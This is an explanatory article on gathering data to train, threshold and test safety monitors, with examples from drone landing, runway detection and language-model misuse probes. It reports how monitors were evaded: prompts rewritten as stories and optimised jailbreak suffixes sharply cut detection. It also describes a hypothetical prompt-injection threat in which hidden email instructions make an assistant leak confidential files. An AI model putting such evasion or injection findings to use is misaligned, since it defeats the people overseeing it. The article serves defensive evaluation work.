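# Representative data for training and testing AI safety monitors

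## What safety monitors are and what data they need

A safety monitor is a component that watches another system while it runs and flags or blocks what it judges unsafe. The idea comes from dependability engineering, which studies how to keep a system safe when parts of it fail. Classical monitors check rules that engineers can write down. For example, a factory robot must stop if the nearest obstacle is closer than its braking distance. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), points out that nobody can write such a rule over the raw pixels of a camera image. Nobody can write one for requests in ordinary language either. Many monitors of machine-learning systems therefore learn from examples. These examples determine what the monitor can detect, and its developers' knowledge of its errors depends on a further set used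 for testing.

*Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022) describes a system for landing a drone, or unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV), in a city after a failure. A neural network labels every pixel of an image taken from about 50 metres up as road, building, tree and so on, and a program picks landing zones with no road, car or building within a safety radius. The network works on a shrunken image because processing the full-resolution one would take about a minute. The monitor then runs the network again at full resolution, but only on the small patch around the best zone, and rejects the zone if any pixel there gets a forbidden label. If the monitor rejects every zone, the drone cuts its motors and opens a parachute where it is. An earlier prototype, described in *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021), caught large stretches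 of road that the network had overlooked but still missed many others.

The other running example concerns misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors developed at Google DeepMind to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash, a large language model, for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed monitors that now run in Google's public Gemini products. Harmful and harmless requests can be similar in this setting. A user who asks how to carry out an SQL injection, which smuggles commands into a database, counts as an attacker, but one who asks how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a known software flaw does not. Harmless cases that look like threats are called hard negatives.

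In both examples "positive" means unsafe: a landing zone with a road in it, a prompt that seeks help with an attack.

### The main forms

**Input checks** compare each incoming image with the vision model's training images before the model processes it. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) monitored a runway detector for landing aircraft by measuring each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejecting images with extreme values. Because these checks don't use information about the model, they also reject unusual images that the model would have handled well.

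**Checks on internals** use activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output. Dario and colleagues recorded the activations for correct runway detections, set ranges that contained them, and treated values outside those ranges as signs of error.

**Output checks** look for predictions that are uncertain or inconsistent, such as an object that appears and disappears across successive video frames. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts an integrity test from satellite navigation to reject faulty estimates of an aircraft's position. The drone monitor is also an output check, because it compares a prediction with a second one made from a sharper image.

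**Text classifiers** classify the prompt, the answer or both, and need no access to the monitored model. The version that Kramár and colleagues tested is a general language model instructed to classify the text that follows. If that model is as large as the one it monitors, it can double the cost of serving a request.

**Activation probes** are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. The model has already computed these activations, so a probe adds very little computation. The best probes of Kramár and colleagues were nearly as accurate as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the price. Each probe works with only one model, so training a probe for a new model requires collecting new activations for every training example.

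**Language models that read an agent's actions** serve as monitors for systems that carry out tasks in many steps. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) prompts a language model to act as a safety auditor. The model receives the task and the response or record of steps, and must answer yes or no on whether misbehaviour occurred. The verdicts depend heavily on which model gives them. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared monitors of written reasoning and found that GPT-4o-mini was the most prone to false alarms and GPT-5-Nano the most prone to misses.

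### From a case to a score to an alarm

Most of these monitors reduce a case to one number and raise an alarm when the number passes a threshold. The simplest probe in the work of Kramár and colleagues shows the steps. The language model splits a prompt into $n$ tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token $j$ the probe takes the vector of activations $x_j$ from a layer near the middle of the model, multiplies it by a vector of learned weights $w$, and averages the results over the prompt:

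$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j + b$$

Here $b$ is a learned constant. A sigmoid function maps $s$ to a score between 0 and 1, and the system raises an alarm if the score exceeds the threshold $\tau$. Training sets $w$ and $b$, but not $\tau$, so that labelled attacks score high and labelled harmless prompts score low.

A lower threshold catches more threats but raises more false alarms. Guerin and colleagues tried a stricter drone monitor that also rejects a landing zone when the network's prediction for one of the zone's pixels is uncertain between a safe and an unsafe label. On unmodified images, the stricter monitor caught 90% of unsafe zones, up from 82%, but rejected 18.7% of safe zones, up from 10.5%. Landings became slightly less safe, because rejecting a good zone sends the drone to a worse one or to the parachute. The original monitor improved the hazard score of the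 chosen zone by 0.144 on average, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible gain, compared with 0.122 for the stricter one. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) reports cases in which a monitor of this kind made the outcome worse than having no monitor.

Some monitors, such as prompted language models, return a verdict directly and have no threshold to adjust. Their developers can change the balance between false alarms and missed cases only by rewording the prompt. Kramár and colleagues tried nine wordings, and none beat the original on both kinds of error. They also combined a probe with a prompted language model, using the probe's verdict when its score was very high or very low and passing the remaining cases to the language model. With about 8% of cases passed on, the combination made fewer errors than either part alone, though the error bars are wide.

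When a monitor tracks behavior over time, developers have to decide what counts as one case, such as a single step or a whole run. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) monitors robots that follow instructions, and computes a score at every step of a task. It raises an alarm at the first step where the score passes the threshold, and a successful run counts as a false alarm if this happens at any step. The false alarm rate can be much higher per run than per step. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a run of 100 steps would trigger at least one 63% of the time.

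### Counting the errors

Dario and colleagues tested their runway monitors on 2,212 synthetic images. An image counts as unsafe if the detector gets it wrong. They ran the input check and the check on internals together with a check that the aircraft was inside its permitted approach path. Their published proportions, multiplied out and rounded, give these counts:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
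| Unsafe (detector wrong) | 215 | 232 | 447 |
| Safe (detector right) | 688 | 1,077 | 1,765 |
| Total | 903 | 1,309 | 2,212 |

The **miss rate** is the share of unsafe cases that raise no alarm, which in this test set is 232 of 447, or 52%. The **false-alarm rate** is the share of safe cases that raise one, here 688 of 1,765, or 39%. **Prevalence** is the share of all cases in operation that are unsafe. In this test set, 447 of 2,212 images are unsafe, or 20%, but that would be a reliable estimate of prevalence in real landings only if the images were a fair sample of them. Denominators matter when comparing publications, because Dario and colleagues give false alarms as a share of all images, which makes the same 688 come out at 31%.

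Both error rates are measured at a single threshold. To compare monitors without fixing a threshold, researchers often use **AUROC**, the probability that a random unsafe case scores higher than a random safe one. Suppose two unsafe cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and three safe ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The unsafe case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Replacing each safe case with ten copies would not change the AUROC, so it does not measure the prevalence of unsafe cases. It also does not measure how many alarms a monitor will raise at the threshold in use, which the people who answer the alarms need to know.

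All of these figures except prevalence depend on both the monitor and the test data. With artificial fog over the images, the drone monitor's miss rate rose from 18% to 34% and its false-alarm rate from 10.5% to 20%. With motion blur, it missed only 6% of unsafe zones but rejected half of the safe ones. Besides degrading the images, fog and blur change which zones the network proposes and therefore which cases reach the monitor.

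The ranking of monitors can also change with the test images. On the ordinary runway images, the check on internals caught about as many errors as the input check, with fewer than half the false alarms. On images with strong artificial noise, which made the detector fail on 82% of them, the input check caught every failure by rejecting every image, while the check on internals caught about one failure in seventeen. Dario and colleagues find rejecting every noisy image acceptable because such noise is rare in practice. That is a claim about the operational distribution (the mix of harmless and threatening cases that the deployed system meets), which their test cannot establish.

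### Three uses of data, and what "representative" means for each

Developers need separate sets of data to fit a monitor's score, set its threshold and test the finished monitor. A monitor tends to perform better on the examples it learned from than on new ones, so a threshold set on those examples would look better than it is. Test results would also look too good if the test reused the examples that set the threshold. Kramár and colleagues shared no prompts between the three sets. They also took ordinary traffic for training from one Google product and ordinary traffic for the other two sets from another, with non-coding prompts for the threshold and coding prompts for the test. They trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on the threshold data.

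"Representative" does not mean the same thing in each place.

Training data must contain the kinds of threat the monitor should detect and the harmless cases that resemble them, with enough of each for the monitor to learn the difference. The proportions need not match those the monitor will see in use. When attacks are very rare, a random sample of traffic would contain almost none, so developers over-sample them. In the Gemini work, for example, cybersecurity experts selected and labelled the short attack prompts. The examples must still be relevant to the conditions in which the system will be used. Dario and colleagues found that only 64% of the training images in their runway dataset fell within the approach conditions their system was designed for, and they dropped the rest.

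To set the threshold, a developer needs harmless cases whose scores are distributed as they will be in use, especially at the high end, because the highest-scoring harmless cases become false alarms. A developer who sets the threshold on bland prompts will get many false alarms if the users are security engineers. The best threshold also depends on how heavily each kind of error is weighted. Kramár and colleagues counted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses.

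A test set has the strictest requirement: it must allow its users to recover the error rates that the monitor will have in the field. A random sample of real operation does this directly. A test set with deliberately chosen proportions can do it too, provided that it records which kind each case belongs to, a kind being a group of similar cases such as images taken in fog. If $m_k$ is the miss rate on kind $k$ and $\pi_k$ is the share of that kind among the unsafe cases in operation, the overall miss rate is

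$$M = \sum_k \pi_k\, m_k$$

The drone monitor, for example, misses 18.4% of unsafe zones in clear images and 34.3% in fog. If one in ten unsafe zones appears in fog, the overall miss rate is 20%; if half do, it is 26%. The overall false alarm rate can be calculated the same way, using the share of safe cases that appear in fog.

The sum is valid only if each kind in the test resembles the same kind in the field. Guerin and colleagues made their fog by altering 70 photographs, so their error rates may not hold for real fog. The shares $\pi_k$ have to come from outside the test set, usually from records of operation. The sum also leaves out any kind that nobody thought to include in the test.

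### Why such data are hard to get

The most important threats are rare, and Ferreira and colleagues note that rare conditions are underrepresented in collected data. A developer who waits for real examples may wait a long time and still have only a few. Rarity also affects what an alarm means, which is covered in the next section.

Some threats are also unknown when the developer assembles the data. Ferreira and colleagues describe a driving network whose training set has no category for animals, so when a dog crosses the road, the network has no correct category for it. They conclude that collected images never cover all the threats a safety-critical system might face, although a thorough safety analysis can cover more of them. Dario and colleagues end by calling for principled ways to collect and select data that match the threats a monitor targets, which suggests that the field still lacked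 them in 2026.

Monitors for misuse also face people who want to avoid detection. Kramár and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite attack prompts as parts of a story. The probe they selected for further study missed 9% of the plain attacks and 42% of the rewritten ones. They say their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence. Such attackers choose the shares $\pi_k$ in the sum above. An attacker who finds that stories get past the monitor will send stories, whereas fog does not become more common because a drone monitor is weak in fog. Once attackers switch, a miss rate averaged over last month's attacks will be too low.

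## How test results relate to performance in operation

An error rate measured on a test set is an average over the cases in that set, so it changes when the mix of cases changes. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester shows it 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports an accuracy of 94%. Another shows it 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy on random photographs of German cats and dogs would be 90.7%. Both testers measured correctly, but a customer who relied on either report would expect the wrong accuracy.

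### The overall miss rate as a weighted sum

The miss rate of a monitor depends on the mix in the same way. If every unsafe case belongs to exactly one kind, the formula $M = \sum_k \pi_k\, m_k$ follows from adding up, kind by kind, the probability that a case is of that kind and the monitor misses it:

$$M = P(\text{no alarm}\mid\text{unsafe}) = \sum_k P(\text{kind } k\mid\text{unsafe})\;P(\text{no alarm}\mid\text{unsafe, kind } k) = \sum_k \pi_k\, m_k$$

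A hypothetical monitor misses 5% of type A threats and 60% of type B threats. On a test set with 90% A and 10% B, its miss rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60% = 10.5%. If the threats in the field are 40% A and 60% B, the same monitor has a miss rate of 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 60% = 38% there.

A monitor's detection rate can vary widely between kinds of attack. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors of language models on twelve families of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safety training. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts from real users, one monitor of the Llama-3 model caught 95.6% of the attacks in one family and 0.2% in another. Its average over the twelve families was 74.2%, but any such average assumes a particular mix of attacks. On Llama-2, the same method caught 57% of attacks if every family counts equally and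 about 51% if every prompt does, because the families range from 19 prompts to 500. Neither weighting is based on records of real attacks.

The sum also depends on how the developer divides cases into kinds. Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each kind. A developer who sorted harmful prompts only by the harm they ask for could break this rule, by grouping prompts that the monitor nearly always catches with prompts that it nearly always misses. Tehabsim and colleagues put 850 different harmful requests into the template of a jailbreak attack called SAA, which adds an optimised string of characters as a suffix. The Llama-3 monitor caught 0.7% of these prompts, but 96.9% of the same requests without the suffix.

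### Correcting wrong proportions

If every kind is present in the test set but in the wrong proportions, the developer can correct the result without collecting new cases. Each test case gets a weight equal to its frequency in the field divided by its frequency in the test:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{field}}(x)}{p_{\text{test}}(x)}$$

Here $x$ describes a case and may be its kind or a longer list of features. The corrected miss rate is the total weight of missed threats divided by the total weight of all threats. The weights in the example are as follows.

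| Kind | Miss rate | Share of test threats | Share of field threats | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 90% | 40% | 0.44 |
| B | 60% | 10% | 60% | 6 |

Among 1,000 test threats, the monitor misses 45 of kind A and 60 of kind B. The weighted misses add up to 45 × 0.44 + 60 × 6 = 380. The weights of all 1,000 threats add up to 1,000, so the field miss rate is 38%. Statisticians call this importance weighting. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) credits Shimodaira (2000) with formulating the problem. Most work since then uses the weights to train models, but they correct test results in the same way.

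The correction makes the estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted cases now determine most of it. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the example, the effective sample size is $1000^2 / (900 \times 0.44^2 + 100 \times 6^2)$, or about 265 with unrounded weights. The 1,000 test cases therefore give an estimate about as precise as 265 threats drawn at random from the field would. The standard error of the 38% estimate is about 3 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for 1,000 random field threats. If only 10 of the 1,000 test threats were of kind B, the effective sample size would be about 28. If 500 were, it would be about 960. A developer who suspects that a kind of threat is common in the field can therefore make the estimate much more precise by adding a few hundred test cases of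 that kind.

A common way to steady the estimate is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1, which shrinks the large ones. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes the choice of exponent as a trade-off between correcting more fully and limiting the variance that large weights cause. A partial correction may give a better model in training, but in a test it makes the estimate less variable while leaving it biased. With an exponent of one half, the example has an effective sample size of about 714 and an estimated miss rate of 21%, which is wrong.

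Importance weighting assumes that cases with the same description are missed equally often in the test and in the field. This is more plausible when the description is detailed, so Wiesbrock recommends dividing the domain as finely as possible. However, Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, prove that adding features to the description never raises the effective sample size in the limit of large samples, and may lower it. With a fixed test set, it makes sense to divide a kind of case only where its parts have different miss rates.

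### Kinds missing from the test set

Weighting can't correct for a kind of case that the test set doesn't contain. If $p_{\text{test}}(x)$ is zero, the weight is undefined, and there is no case to apply it to. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) formally states the condition that anything that can occur in the target distribution must also be able to occur in the source.

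When this condition fails, nothing in the calculation shows it. Suppose the test set in the example had 1,000 threats of kind A and none of kind B. Every case would get the same weight, so the effective sample size would be the full 1,000. The estimated miss rate would be 5%, although the true rate in the field would still be 38%.

A developer who can guess how common the untested kinds of threat are can bound the monitor's overall miss rate. If untested kinds make up a share $u$ of field threats, and the correctly weighted miss rate on the other kinds is $M_0$, the overall rate lies between $(1-u)M_0$ and $(1-u)M_0 + u$. If $M_0$ is 38% and $u$ is 10%, the overall rate is between 34% and 44%. However, $u$ is hard to estimate because it covers threats that nobody has listed.

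*Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) gives two examples of how test results can hide poor performance in conditions that the test set's labels leave out. A component that recognises stop signs missed 3.33% of them in a standard set of German traffic-sign images. The images had no label for snow, and when the engineers added artificial snow, the miss rate rose to 32.6%. The second component marks railway tracks in images. Its test set appeared nearly complete because it covered 712 of the 714 possible pairs (99.7%) of the labels the engineers had listed for weather, surroundings and objects. But the list left out fog, a common kind of weather, and with artificial fog the component's score for overlap with the correct labels fell from 57.68% to 43.87%. Both examples test perception components, and the snow and fog are synthetic, so the size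 of the drop on a real foggy line is uncertain.

### Why the field mix of threats is seldom known

The field frequencies are usually unknown and have to be estimated from samples. This is feasible for harmless cases. If threats are rare, a random sample of traffic is almost entirely harmless, so a developer can compare it with the harmless part of the test set without labelling every case. To do the same for threats, the developer would need a random sample of the threats in the field, which would require a detector that misses none of them.

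Alarm records can give the wrong mix of threats because they contain only the threats that the monitor caught. Out of 1,000 field threats in the example, the monitor raises an alarm on 380 of the 400 of kind A and on 240 of the 600 of kind B. The recorded threats are therefore 61% A and 39% B, and a developer who used those shares in the sum would get a miss rate of 26% when the true rate is 38%. Dividing the count for each kind by the monitor's catch rate for that kind recovers the right mix, provided the test measured the catch rates correctly. This correction doesn't work for a kind that the monitor always misses, because the records contain no threats of that kind.

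The mathematical guarantees are also weakest for threats. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much of the existing work assumes that the ratio of an input's frequency in operation to its frequency in the test set either has an upper limit or is known exactly. An attack that is rare in the test set but suddenly becomes common in operation has a very large ratio, which nobody knows in advance.

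A guess at the real mix can be further from the truth than the original test mix was, so Wiesbrock's argument that any approximation is better than none is too strong. For example, if the field had 90% A and 10% B, a developer who reweighted to 40% A and 60% B would replace a correct estimate of 10.5% with a wrong one of 38%.

When the shares of the different kinds are uncertain, their separate miss rates are more informative than the average. The overall rate always lies between the lowest and highest of them, here 5% and 60%, and an attacker who knows the monitor's weak point can push it to the upper end. Separate rates are also needed where an average would be unfair. Wiesbrock gives the example of a train that is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million. A system that misses light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people twice in 100 million roughly meets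 that requirement on average, but its miss rate for dark-skinned people is twice the limit. He concludes that testers must demonstrate the required rate for each group.

### Rare threats and false alarms

Even if a monitor's miss rate and false-alarm rate are the same in operation as in testing, the proportion of its alarms that are real usually differs. Suppose a service handles one million conversations, of which 100 are threats, and its monitor has a miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The monitor catches 95 of the threats but also raises about 10,000 false alarms on the 999,900 harmless conversations, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real.

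The proportion of alarms that are real is called precision. With prevalence $r$, miss rate $m$ and false-alarm rate $f$, the formula, which *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives in a slightly different notation, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r(1-m)}{r(1-m) + (1-r)f}$$

On a test set with 100 threats and 100 harmless conversations, the same monitor would raise 95 true alarms and one false one, a precision of 99%, compared with 0.9% in the field. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) for the finding that summary measures based on precision depend on prevalence in a way that AUROC does not.

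Lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more than lowering the miss rate. A monitor that caught all 100 threats would raise only five more true alarms, and there would still be 10,000 false ones. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, there would be about 100 false alarms and 95 true ones, so nearly half of all alarms would be real. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure (2025)* expresses the same relation as odds. The odds that an alarm is real are the odds that a random case is a threat, multiplied by $(1-m)/f$. In the first calculation, the starting odds are only 1 to 9,999, so even a factor of 95 leaves most alarms false.

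At a large enough scale, even a false positive rate of 0.01% may be too high. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) revisits an example from Caswell and colleagues (2020), in which a program searches the web for text in a rare language. The program finds 9,900 of the 10,000 documents in that language. If it also wrongly accepts 0.01% of 100 billion other documents, it collects 10 million in the wrong language, and the collection is useless.

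This calculation has to use the false-alarm rate for the real mix of harmless cases, and a small group of those cases can produce most of the false alarms. Suppose that 1% of the million conversations come from security engineers, and that the monitor wrongly flags 5% of those but only 0.01% of the rest. The engineers account for about 500 false alarms and everyone else for about 100. Testing without security engineers would suggest that half of all alarms are real, but in operation only about one in seven would be.

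The assumed prevalence is often a guess. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests language models as monitors of unethical behaviour by other models, calculates precision for a prevalence of 8%. This is an estimate of the share of user queries that are malicious, which *PreAct-Bench* acknowledges is only a proxy for how often a model misbehaves. It counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25% of unethical cases and at least 70% of its alarms are real. None of the models it evaluated achieved the balance it considers necessary for deployment. Whether a monitor meets the 70% requirement depends heavily on the assumed prevalence. A monitor that only just met both limits at 8% would have a false-alarm rate of about 2.8%. With the same error rates, if one case in 10,000 were unethical, fewer than 0.3% of its alarms would be real.

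### How many cases a claim needs

A monitor can make no errors in a test and still have an error rate above zero. If the true rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no errors in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A developer who sees no errors in $n$ cases can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about $3/n$. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. The paper attributes the formula to Hanley and applies it to samples of more than 30.

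If a monitor catches all of 300 test threats, the result supports a miss rate under 1%. The service above needs a false-alarm rate under 0.01% for half of its alarms to be real, and showing that requires 30,000 harmless cases without an alarm. With $n$ test cases, one error raises the limit from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, so one miss in 300 threats supports only a miss rate under 1.6%.

These limits apply to the mix of threats that the developer sampled. If 300 threats are spread evenly over twelve kinds, each kind has 25, and catching all 25 of one kind shows only that the miss rate for that kind is below about 11%. To claim "under 1%" for each kind, the developer needs 300 cases of each, or 3,600 in all. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a threat, the developer would have to search about three million randomly chosen conversations to find 300.

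When some errors are expected, the sample size depends on the precision required. For small error rates, Wiesbrock gives the approximation $n \geq (z/d)^2\,\hat{p}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the estimated error rate, $d$ is the largest acceptable deviation and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Measuring a miss rate of about 5% to within one percentage point requires roughly 1,900 randomly chosen threats.

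All of these counts assume that the cases are independent, and near-duplicates are not. Suppose a developer writes ten attack prompts and has a language model paraphrase each one thirty times. If the monitor treats all paraphrases of a prompt alike, the 300 cases contain only ten independent results, and a test with no misses shows only that the miss rate is below about 26%. Cases from one source may also share a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in that dataset but has nothing to do with the threat. A monitor that relies on the shortcut will get all of those cases right for the same reason.

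In the jailbreak data of Tehabsim and colleagues, for example, the 500 SAA prompts in the original collection all share one underlying request and differ mainly in their suffixes. On Llama-2, their scores are so close together that a slight change of threshold raised the share of these attacks caught from 11% to 100%, while the false-alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. To find out whether the low figure was specific to that request, the researchers built the set of 850 different requests described above, and the monitor caught 11% of those too. The original 500 prompts could not have shown that the low figure held for other requests. Tehabsim and colleagues also caution that their error bars cover only variation within the families of attack they tested, not new families.

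Recordings of continuous operation have the same problem. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that allows or blocks the manoeuvres a self-driving car proposes. Successive decisions during one approach to a junction are nearly the same case. The paper calculates the lowest confidence in the monitor that a sceptical assessor could justify after a run without failures. If the assessor is certain that the decisions are independent, this confidence keeps growing as the run gets longer. If the assessor has any doubt, it grows at first and then falls towards zero, because a very long run without failures may also mean that the car stayed in easy conditions.

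### From a test set to a whole operating domain

Software engineers faced the problem of unrepresentative tests long before machine learning. They call the frequencies with which different demands reach a system its operational profile, a term for which *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) cites Musa (1993). *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) uses the profile in a weighted sum like the one above and recalculates the risk when monitoring shows that the profile has changed. It assigns a class of inputs with $t$ tests a failure probability of $1/(2+t)$. An untested class therefore gets a failure probability of $1/2$, which is a sensible penalty for a known gap in testing.

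For vehicles and trains, the counterpart of the profile is a description of the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system has to work. Wiesbrock proposes listing everything that can occur in the domain, with its properties, and giving each a frequency. Engineers also specify how the properties depend on one another (skiers, for example, are unlikely in hot, dry regions), and an algorithm calculates the frequency of every combination. Engineers can then draw test cases at random from the model or use it to reweight old results. Wiesbrock demonstrates the modelling for automatic trains and cites earlier experiments in which even rough models of the frequencies gave better results than test sets that covered all combinations evenly.

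The approach depends on the list being complete, and Sahu and Carlan are less confident that it can be. They think it is hard to extend test results to an entire operational domain, because the test data may be biased or unbalanced, or may contain too few of the situations that matter for safety. They also point out that ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, requires datasets to approximate the real world but gives no practical guidance on collecting them.

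Salako and Muhammad make claims about one narrow slice of the domain at a time, such as dry city streets by day, at junctions with traffic lights, at 10 to 15 metres per second, with one version of the software. A neighbouring range of speeds is a different slice. Their results apply only while neither the software nor the environment changes significantly. These limits make each claim easier to defend, but a claim about the whole domain still requires results for every slice and the share of operation that falls into each.

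Their work also shows that records of operation have to distinguish misses from false alarms. In their illustration, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions in one slice, with two false alarms and two misses. That is an error rate of 0.008% per decision, but if only 20 of the proposed manoeuvres were dangerous, the monitor missed 10% of them. The researchers also calculated the effect of a single failure after about 900 billion decisions without one. If the records show which type of failure it was, the sceptical assessor needs about 10 trillion further decisions without failure to regain 95% confidence. If they show only that something failed, a thousandth of that number appears to be enough, so less detailed records lead to a more optimistic conclusion.

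Even with detailed records, engineers cannot always tell whether an alarm was false. If a monitor makes a car brake and no collision follows, the car might have been safe even if it had not braked. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, usually in simulation, so the false-alarm rate they obtain depends on the simulation.

Sahu and Carlan recommend a monitor that rejects inputs unlike the tested ones, to handle conditions that no test covers. In their stop-sign experiment, such a monitor reduced the miss rate on snowy images from 32.6% to 7.9%, counting only the images it let through. But the engineers knew by then that snow was a problem, so the result does not show how the monitor would handle conditions they had not thought of.

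## Turning a threat analysis into a data specification

Before engineers could test stop-sign recognition in snow, they had to identify snow as a condition to test. Safety engineers have an established way to list such conditions before anyone collects data. They start from the harm and work back to the inputs that could lead to it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) asks developers to identify every way a machine-learning component can contribute to a hazardous event, for example through a HAZOP (hazard and operability) study. In a HAZOP, a team goes through a system's functions and asks what would happen if each one was not performed, was performed too late or did too much. Developers can use the answers to decide which objects and situations a dataset has to contain.

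The route from hazards to data has five steps:

1. Identify the hazards, and how errors of the monitored system could cause them.
2. List the threats, meaning the inputs, events or behaviours that could lead to those errors.
3. Describe the conditions under which each threat occurs.
4. Decide how many cases the data need for each threat and condition, and which harmless cases should accompany them.
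5. Check the finished dataset against this specification.

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019) describes four properties that the data should have: relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. A set of German road signs is not relevant to a system for British roads. A set of animal pictures is incomplete if each kind of animal always appears against the same background. Balance concerns proportions inside the dataset, such as the number of examples in each class, and accuracy concerns faulty sensors and labels. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) uses the same four properties and also requires developers to record their assumptions about the operating environment.

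### Example: a car that brakes for pedestrians

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, used this approach for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. When the radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network decides whether the camera image shows a pedestrian. If the network detects one, a monitor checks the image, mainly for signs that it differs from the training data. The car brakes only if the monitor accepts the image.

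All the participating organisations identified two hazards in a workshop. The system could miss a pedestrian, which can be fatal, though the driver can still brake. The car could also brake hard for something other than a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. This can also be fatal, and the driver cannot prevent it. The team made the neural network responsible for finding pedestrians and the monitor responsible for preventing ghost braking.

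This division determines which data the monitor needs. The monitor receives an image only after the network has found a pedestrian in it, so the monitor cannot catch pedestrians the network misses. Images of missed pedestrians would help improve the network, but they would never reach the monitor.

The team limited the operating conditions to clear daylight on a rural single-lane road, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. It still wrote 20 data requirements. For example, the data must include pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres and at every pace from standing still to running at 15 km/h. A table links the data requirements to the safety requirements they support, so a reviewer can check for safety requirements that no data requirement supports.

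The team produced the cases by varying the conditions systematically. Pedestrians cross from either side at four speeds, seven angles and ten distances, which gives 560 scenarios, and they walk along the road in another 56. Repeating each of these with eight human figures gives 4,928 scenarios. Only 100 scenarios cover ghost braking, and in these a sphere, cube, cone, pyramid or cylinder crosses the road.

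These scenarios have several gaps when compared with the requirements. The slowest pedestrian moves at 1 metre per second, so nobody stands still. Borg and colleagues mention animals and traffic cones as possible causes of ghost braking, but the shapes include a cone and no animal. The team also took its list of pedestrian types from the simulator's catalogue, where all the children are boys, instead of from observations of traffic. A coverage check against that list would not reveal that girls are missing from the data, because they are missing from the list too.

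The evidence for the monitor is especially thin. The team reserved cubes and pyramids for the final test, a total of 40 scenarios. Even if all 40 were independent and the monitor made no errors, they would support only the claim that its miss rate is below about 7%. The monitor also receives only the objects that the network mistakes for pedestrians. Borg and colleagues list the weakness of simulated negative examples (objects that are not pedestrians) among their main lessons.

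### Example: an assistant that reads email

The same steps work for a language model. A hypothetical assistant reads a company's email, opens its files and sends replies, and a monitor can block any reply. One hazard is that the assistant sends a confidential file to an outsider. Another is that the monitor blocks an urgent, legitimate reply. Threats that could lead to the first hazard include an incoming email with hidden instructions for the assistant, an employee who asks it to send a confidential file outside the company, and a mix-up between two recipients with similar names.

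For the hidden instructions, the developer might list these conditions:

| Condition | Values |
|---|---|
| Place of the instruction | message, quoted earlier message, attachment |
| Language | English, German, Japanese |
| Length of the email thread | short, long |
| Wording | direct order, disguised as a routine request |

There are 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 combinations. If a monitor catches all 300 attacks in a test, that supports a claim that its miss rate is below 1%. Supporting that claim for every combination would take 36 × 300 = 10,800 attacks.

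A smaller plan is to test just enough combinations to include every pair of values, such as Japanese with an attachment or a long thread with a disguised request. Nine well-chosen combinations are enough, which means 2,700 attacks at 300 per combination. This plan can miss a weakness that appears only when three conditions coincide.

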